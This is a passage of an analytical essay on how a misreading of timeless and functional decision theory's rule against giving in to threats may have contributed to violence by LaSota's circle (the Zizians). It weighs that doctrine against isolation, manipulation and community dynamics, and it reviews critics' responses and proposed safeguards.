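The 2019 flyer's writers also made a threat when they vowed that "good" would punish the builders of hell. Under the theory, a threatener has a reason to go ahead only if the threat is likely to make the targets give in. The flyer's intended readers, alumni of CFAR's workshops, were more likely than most people to have heard the argument for ignoring threats.

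The doctrine of never surrendering also does badly when both sides follow it. In the earlier game of chicken, two drivers who never swerve will crash, whereas a follower of TDT who meets an exact copy will swerve. The doctrine therefore fails even in the case where TDT differs most clearly from CDT.

### Resisting arrest

An acquaintance of Maia Pasek wrote in 2025 that LaSota seemed to have made officers carry her out because she had concluded from TDT that cooperating with police is a bad policy. He thought that shooting at officers who come to arrest you probably rests on similar reasoning, because police who expect to get shot have less reason to come. He was inferring these motives, and he had known Pasek but not the people at the later shootings. Prosecutors haven't charged LaSota with shooting anyone, and Youngblut, whom they accuse of firing at Border Patrol agents, has pleaded not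 guilty.

Going limp does the resister little harm, perhaps adding a charge, and delays the police by a few minutes. It didn't keep the police away in this case. Protesters often have good reasons to go limp, such as attracting attention or showing that they don't consent, but those reasons depend on other people seeing it.

Violent resistance has to prevent nearly every arrest to be worthwhile. Suppose going quietly means a year in jail, and fighting means losing the equivalent of 30 years, allowing for a long sentence and the risk of death. Let a be the chance that the police, expecting a fight, leave you alone. With a policy of fighting, you then lose 30(1 − a) years on average, compared with one year if you go quietly. Fighting is better only if a is greater than 29/30, or about 97%.

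The real value of a is probably close to zero, and police may be more dangerous when they expect resistance. The theory's argument for refusing works only if threateners stay away when they expect refusal. But police presumably sent more people to the 2019 protest than they would have if they had expected the protesters to go quietly.

FDT sometimes recommends accepting death, as in MacAskill's bomb case. But that advice relies on an almost perfect predictor, and no police force can predict behavior nearly that accurately. Submitting to an arrest also leaves a person free to stay silent, plead not guilty and sue afterwards.

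### Yudkowsky's strong version of the rule

LaSota isn't solely to blame for the misunderstanding, because Yudkowsky often stated the rule without its conditions. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* reproduces his remark about rocks, in which he wrote that, with one exception, an agent "doesn't benefit from building into itself a capacity to respond to threats". A reader could easily overlook how much the word "threats" leaves out.

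His fiction puts it even more strongly. *planecrash*, a long online story he began with a co-author in 2021, follows Keltham, a man from a world called dath ilan, where people learn that ideal agents never give in to threats. In *Rational actors don't respond to threats*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader concluded that this was "a considered philosophical position" and important to the plot, though the story had not yet fully explained it. The story began two years after the protest, so it can't have inspired what LaSota did there, but it shows that people near the theory's source were willing to use the slogan.

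The characters' rule is narrower than it sounds, because "threat" in the story translates a technical term for a penalty that someone would impose only because they expected the target to respond to it. Dath ilan's government exiles murderers because it wants them gone, whether or not exile deters anybody, so exile isn't a threat. Robbers who would gain by killing a farmer and taking his wheat aren't making a threat either, and on one reader's interpretation the farmer should hand over the wheat. Another reader pointed out that this gives every robber a reason to pretend to be willing to kill.

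The characters don't always follow the rule. When a senior official in dath ilan destroys her own brain to make a warning credible, the government heeds it, although by its own principles it should ignore such gestures. One reader concludes that "we don't give in to threats" is partly an aspiration, and that it stays mostly true because the society has arranged for threats to be rare.

This technical definition does give LaSota some support. Real governments impose many penalties mainly to deter people, and by dath ilan's standard those would count as threats. But even if a tax penalty is a threat, the tax office doesn't predict what each person will do, and it doesn't lose by enforcing the law. One commenter considered sometimes refusing to pay taxes to discourage the government from demanding them, but saw that this wouldn't work because the government is far stronger and can crush the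 few who refuse while nearly everyone else pays. Another reader replied that if most people reasoned well enough, they would overthrow an unfair government instead of giving in. That may be true, but a person living among people who pay can't act as though they were about to revolt.

### No agreed test of dependence

A defender of the doctrine can also point out that the theory has no agreed way to tell when one choice depends on another. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) illustrates the problem with a thousand identical agents who can each pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1 million, while volunteers get nothing. The agents can't communicate or choose at random, so they all do the same thing, and the better result is for nobody to volunteer and everyone to get $0.

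Now give each agent a serial number from 1 to 1,000. A policy such as "volunteer only if your number is 1" would be worth almost $999,000 to each agent before it learned its number. The version of FDT that chooses whole policies can select this one, but many others are equally good, and the theory doesn't specify how to choose among them. In loops's view, an agent using the version that chooses single acts would probably never volunteer, because the agents have seen different numbers and so their choices count as independent. The two versions can therefore give different answers about whether near-perfect copies depend on each other. Applying the theory to a tenant and a sheriff requires much more judgement.

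Some critics think that no test is possible. The 2017 paper on FDT describes the difficulty of working out what would follow from a different output as "technical rather than philosophical". jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues that it is philosophical as well, and that the question has no well-defined answer. If so, nobody can make the theory precise. (The argument concerns the 2017 version of FDT, not TDT or UDT.)

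This gap leaves room for self-serving answers. Someone who already wants to fight can describe the police as predictors and every defeat as an acceptable loss under a good policy, while someone who wants to pay a blackmailer can just as easily say that the blackmailer isn't really modelling them. The theory gives no way to refute either claim. But a person can roughly check whether refusing works by looking at whether known refusers get fewer demands from the same source. There is little sign that they do when the demands come from courts or police.

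### Iran and the slogan

People far from any violence repeat the slogan too. *Iran and FDT*, a 2026 LessWrong post about foreign policy, starts from much the same rule as LaSota's. It credits FDT with one of the strongest formal arguments for never giving in to blackmail or threats, and then asks why Iran, which it considers the closest real example of a state that behaves this way, has done so badly. It gives three reasons:

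1. Refusing deters only an opponent that calculates coherently. American administrations change every four to eight years, and a new one may convince itself that Iran will fold, so Iran loses part of the deterrence it has paid for.
2. Iran's leaders didn't choose this posture as a deliberate commitment. It grew out of revolutionary ideology and the trauma of the 1953 coup, and they can't easily concede without endangering their hold on power. This makes Iran look more threatening and tempts other countries to interfere in its politics.
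3. Iran's adversaries aren't simply blackmailers. They have real interests in its nuclear programme and its regional allies, so a negotiated compromise could leave both sides better off than endless refusal.

The first and third reasons match the theory's conditions about whether the opponent predicts well and whether its demands are blackmail. The second is weaker because a blackmailer who knows that a victim will refuse has the same reason to stay away whether the refusal comes from strategy, pride or fear of a coup. But the second reason does explain why Iran couldn't make exceptions when a concession would have benefited it.

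The post blames this posture for decades of sanctions and bombing, a ruined economy and the emigration of many of Iran's richest and best-educated citizens. One country's history can't show how much of that came from refusing. A more compliant Iran might have faced more demands, and nobody can count the threats that other states dropped because they expected it to refuse. The post's proposed alternative, hiring lobbyists and appearing harmless while building up power, is also untested in Iran.

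A commenter asked people to stop saying that FDT tells you never to give in to threats. The commenter wrote that the theory recommends this only against "sufficiently good simulators whose behavior depends on their simulation of you", which "almost never applies", and that the rule in *planecrash* isn't FDT. This is the right defense of the theory, but it leaves the theory with little advice for governments. In another discussion, readers considered Mao's China as a state that seemed to gain by ignoring threats. One of them answered that ordinary game theory explains any such success, because others expect to gain less by threatening a country that has convinced them it won't give in.

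## How much did the theory contribute to the harm?

A misreading of TDT probably made some of the violence more likely, but the evidence doesn't show by how much, and isolation and personal conflict may have mattered more. Someone may have fought the police because of TDT even though the theory gives them almost no reason to, since people often act on bad arguments. The explanations below assume that the people charged did what prosecutors allege, which no court has decided.

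### Acting on a strange idea

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, concludes in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) that the Zizians turned violent because they believed a version of decision theory in which the right response to a threat is always to escalate. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with LaSota's circle and other troubled groups. Many academics who study such groups treat the groups' beliefs as rationalisations and think the real control comes from threats, sleep deprivation or a manipulative leader. Most interviewees said this wasn't true of their groups.

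Brennan's best evidence is that they had argued for this version seriously and coherently long before anyone used a weapon, so they can't have invented it afterwards as an excuse. But an earlier belief isn't necessarily a cause. A person who already tends to escalate quarrels may be both attracted to the doctrine and more likely to become violent. The temperament would then produce both the belief and the violence, like the gene in the chewing-gum case.

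Brennan also points out that Maximilian Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she would have had no chance to coerce him. This is weaker evidence, because Snyder's apparent link to Teresa Youngblut suggests that he was more than a solitary reader, and the motive prosecutors allege, silencing a witness, can be explained without decision theory. Brennan acknowledges that any account of how the group worked internally is speculative, because there are no former members to interview and people who join tend to drop their old friends.

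Maia Pasek's case is better evidence that someone could live by TDT without LaSota's influence, since an acquaintance remembers Pasek reasoning in its terms before Pasek and LaSota were in contact. But nobody has accused Pasek of violence, so the acquaintance's memories suggest that the theory can govern a person's choices, not that it makes people dangerous. Another reader, who had studied Pasek's blog, thought that a frightened and perfectionist side of Pasek had used TDT as a reason for relentless self-discipline. That reader was guessing about a stranger, but the guess fits the blog.

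The evidence that ideas of this kind distressed LaSota is more direct. *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I.* (Beam, 2025), a *New York Times* report, quotes a blog post in which LaSota described coming to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, a coalition of hostile AIs would torture her until the end of the universe. This reverses Roko's argument, in which the threat was to people who did too little. The post does not show that her fear led to violence.

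### Can a theory be to blame for a misreading?

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, offered a different explanation in *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy*, an essay from June 2023, after three of the six deaths. It also covered FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed the year before and whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had close ties to effective altruism. In the comments, readers argued about how much blame the theories deserved.

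One commenter proposed that "taking ideas seriously isn't healthy", and thought LaSota was one of the few people who really accepted that you should always act as though someone were simulating you to find out what kind of agent you are. A person who believed this might react violently to a small slight, because it would also send a message to whoever was running the simulation.

Another commenter objected that the violence made no sense even by LaSota's own standards. If you think the whole future might become a place of torture for animals, killing one associate's parents does nothing to prevent it and could destroy your group. The commenter assumed that the group had killed the Zajkos, and thought it more likely that LaSota wanted to strengthen her ties with her followers and her status among them. No prosecutor has charged her over those deaths.

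A third reader argued that a theory isn't responsible for conclusions that don't follow from it, so LaSota's "corrupted brand" of TDT no more discredits decision theory than Deepak Chopra, a wellness author who invokes quantum physics, discredits quantum mechanics. The comparison is a fair defence of the theory's truth. But if a patient refused treatment after reading a muddled book about quantum healing, the book would still have contributed to the harm, even though physicists had done nothing wrong.

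The same reader went further, saying that anyone who could misread a theory so badly must already have had another problem. Others answered that people will always make some mistakes in applying theories, and that these may be more disastrous than mistakes in following custom. If so, people who rely unusually heavily on theory will do more damage even when their theories are correct. Someone replied that the causation runs the other way, since grandiose people invent theories to justify what they already want to do, while most people use theories without doing harm.

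As one commenter noticed, the Chopra argument is also limited because defenders of any doctrine can blame its failures on misapplication, as some communists do with communist states. The defence is stronger than usual for TDT because Yudkowsky and Soares published their conditions for refusing blackmail before the violence, and those conditions exclude most of the demands LaSota's circle faced. But Yudkowsky often stated the rule without those conditions, which weakens the defence.

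### Isolation, grievance and the wish to belong

Habryka himself thinks that people mostly "turn crazy" because they want to fit in. He guesses that about 90% of people could be pushed into extreme beliefs or violence by the wrong social setting. His essay describes how a fairly normal group can become such a setting:

1. The group organises itself around a demanding standard, such as devotion to God or doing as much good as possible.
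2. Members earn respect by showing that they live up to it.
3. Insecure members, or members competing for something scarce, make larger sacrifices and profess more extreme beliefs.
4. People who dislike this leave, so those who remain are more committed on average.
5. The remaining members then have to go further to prove themselves.

Intelligence doesn't prevent this, because members try to do what they think the others expect. Each may privately find the standard foolish and still act on it.

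Habryka suggests that LaSota's circle gave insecure people somewhere to belong but demanded extraordinary devotion in return. He gives his whole hypothesis less than a 50% chance of being right, though he prefers it to any alternative. He notes that monks who compete in devotion may end up meditating all day, whereas people whose standard involves changing the world may end up committing fraud or terrorism. So even if the pressure to conform drove members to extremes, the theory could still have contributed, because the doctrine of never surrendering could have shaped what those extremes were.

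Anna Salamon, CFAR's director, emphasises manipulation. According to SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025), she said LaSota gathered intelligent transgender women who were "extremely vulnerable and isolated" and controlled them partly by depriving them of food and sleep. Salamon told Beam that LaSota and her friends had hoped to be main characters in the effort to save the world, found that they weren't, and decided to become main characters anyway. Salamon knew LaSota personally, but she isn't a neutral witness, because she ran one of the organisations that LaSota accused of wrongdoing.

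Beam thinks the killings seemed to owe less to ideology than to revenge and mental health problems. There are possible ordinary motives for the incidents. Max Read noted in his newsletter in January 2025 that the first attack on Lind came a few days before the tenants were due to be evicted. Beam reports that Michelle Zajko had written of "abuse" by her parents and might inherit their estate. She is awaiting trial, and a possible motive does not prove guilt.

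Some ideological explanations also fit the victims poorly, since none of them worked in factory farming or was building AI. A doctrine of escalating every conflict fits better, because its followers would treat anyone in their way as an enemy, including a landlord or an officer at a traffic stop. But people who have never heard of decision theory also attack landlords and shoot at police. The doctrine explains the deaths of the Zajkos less well, because there are no reports that they were threatening anyone.

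Researchers on extremism have added little on this point. NCITE's *The Zizians Explained* (2025), a short report by a US counterterrorism research centre, describes the group's belief as "violent rationalism" but doesn't mention decision theory. It says that LaSota and a co-founder felt isolated from other rationalists because they were transgender, and came to regard them as authoritarians with evil intent. Twelve of its thirteen sources are news reports, so it isn't much of an independent check on the press. Molle's *Zizians, the rise of the vegan cult* says that a niche philosophical movement became an organised and radicalised network, but it describes this change more than it explains it.

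Calling the group a cult doesn't explain the change either. Newcombe, Harvey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cults and Online Violent Extremism* that people usually use the word to pass judgement. According to NH Journal, Zajko rejected it in a letter from jail, complaining that news reports made her and her friends sound like the Manson family.

### A community that acts on arguments

Some writers partly blame the rationalist community. Read thinks it attracts people who feel inadequate, want friends and will follow an argument to a strange conclusion. Most people can protect themselves by saying "that sounds nuts" without rebutting the argument, but rationalists regard this as a failure to engage. Brennan describes two virtues that become risky when combined: "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing goals even by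 unusual or rule-breaking methods. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew some of LaSota's associates, told Brennan that some people who distrust ordinary experts find a different authority to think for them instead of thinking for themselves.

Expecting catastrophe may make this worse. Salamon told Beam that many in the community expect AI to either bring utopia or kill everyone, which she called "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". One of Brennan's interviewees, who was familiar with the Zizians, said that when the stakes are this high, small things seem enormous and serious ones stop standing out. A gunfight with police may then feel no more exceptional than an argument about who washed the dishes.

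These criticisms come largely from people inside the community, who have less reason than outsiders to exaggerate its faults. But Brennan also credits the habits they describe with rationalists' early and accurate warnings about COVID-19 and their early concern about AI.

Others think the community mainly attracted people who were already at risk. One commenter on Habryka's essay compared predictions of AI catastrophe to flypaper for people looking for something to go crazy about. Habryka replied that little in the beliefs of LaSota's circle depended on AI, though LaSota had called the threat from AI "the most important problem in the world". Yudkowsky told Beam that early rationalists had made a point of tolerating weird people, and that some of them turned out to be "genuinely crazy and in a contagious way among the susceptible".

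The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated a chance of about 55% that LaSota would have led a different cult if she had never found rationalism. Even if he is right, that cult might not have been linked to any deaths.

### What can comparisons show?

Five people face murder charges, out of the many thousands who have presumably read about TDT or the basilisk. Suppose there are 100,000 such readers. The United States has roughly six murders a year for every 100,000 people, so an average group of that size would have about 13 murders in the 26 months between the first death and the last. The number of charges is therefore no evidence that readers of decision theory are unusually violent. It doesn't show that they are safe either, since an educated group should have a lower rate than average and nobody knows how many readers there are.

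The result is different if the comparison is with LaSota's circle. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported that seven people linked to the group were in jail awaiting trial. Five of them now face murder charges. The other two are LaSota and Daniel Blank, who was arrested with her in Maryland and freed on bail that February, according to Fortune (2026). Even if the circle had included 100 people, five would be an extraordinary share. Something about this circle seems to have mattered, but its members were exposed to the doctrine and to LaSota while also living with poverty, lost sleep and a shared grievance against police, so the numbers can't separate these possible causes.

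Other troubled groups are the closest comparison. Brennan describes Leverage Research, an organisation where some researchers came to believe in demons, and Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp whose leader allegedly abused people. Both came out of the same community, and their members were isolated and spent long hours analysing one another. Both left some people badly hurt, but Brennan doesn't link either to a killing. Benton House, a shared home for young rationalists, seems to have helped its residents. One resident, Mike Blume, arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed, and believed that the future depended on his getting out of bed. He learned to program and recovered.

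These cases suggest that vulnerability and high stakes aren't enough to produce violence, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the doctrine of never surrendering contributed. LaSota's personality could explain the difference equally well. Four groups are also too few to rule out chance, especially when people chose them because they were memorable. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, and that their dysfunction is just more interesting.

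Accepting the doctrine doesn't seem to be enough to cause harm either. In a LessWrong thread, *Re introduction of a rationalist dragon and clarifications*, a former close associate of LaSota denies taking part in any violence or being in touch with the people the community fears. Someone replied that readers couldn't be confident of this from public information. No prosecutor has charged the associate over a death.

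Most of the accounts date from after the arrests, when people already knew what they were trying to explain. A friend may remember an odd conversation about decision theory but forget many more about everyday matters such as rent. Statements from before the violence, such as LaSota's blog posts, avoid this problem, but journalists and critics chose which ones to quote.

### What have people done in response?

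Rationalists first tried to keep LaSota away. LessWrong banned her, some organisers hired security guards, and after the deaths in Pennsylvania someone posted a warning telling people to call the police if they saw her. Some members later wished they had excluded her sooner. Excluding someone who threatens others protects people at an event, but it can leave that person's friends with nobody else to talk to. Brennan therefore advises people to stay in touch with anyone whose group is becoming dysfunctional, and to have normal conversations with them instead of making them defend the group.

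Several proposals would help whichever explanation is right. Habryka recommends belonging to more than one social group and avoiding secrecy, because secrecy stops outsiders from pointing out mistakes. Brennan suggests keeping work, housing and therapy separate, and doing things that can visibly fail, such as writing software. Lopez, another LessWrong user, criticises the community in *Adele Lopez's Shortform* for being blasé about how many members experience psychosis, and thinks its leaders haven't responded appropriately. Nobody has tested whether any of these measures prevents violence.

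People also disagree about whether to discuss dangerous ideas openly. When Yudkowsky banned discussion of the basilisk, he removed the rebuttals along with the argument. LaSota's critics have mostly discussed her ideas openly, publishing explanations of her doctrine and glossaries of her private terms. One LessWrong reader welcomed a glossary because it showed that she literally meant her claim that every brain contains two people, which made the claim harder for admirers to soften. Another warned against portraying her as a cartoon villain, because a curious person who then found her writing more sensible than expected might trust it too much.

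Refuting the ideas openly seems better than staying silent, since they are already public and silence would leave only their supporters discussing them. But refutation will work only on people who hold the ideas because they find them convincing. People who profess them to keep their friends and a place to live need friends and housing elsewhere.

Brennan would also like rationalists to talk more about "ethical injunctions", which are rules against acts such as murder that hold even when you have a very good argument for breaking them. A related suggestion is to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, particularly if it ends by permitting harm, because each added step, like each assumption behind the basilisk, is another chance to be wrong.

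TDT gives its followers a reason to accept such a rule. They are choosing a policy for every case in which someone who reasons as they do becomes convinced that killing is justified. If nearly all of those people are mistaken, the best policy is to refuse to kill, however convincing the argument seems. The rule has to forbid harm, though, unlike the duty LaSota felt in the quarrel with her housemate.
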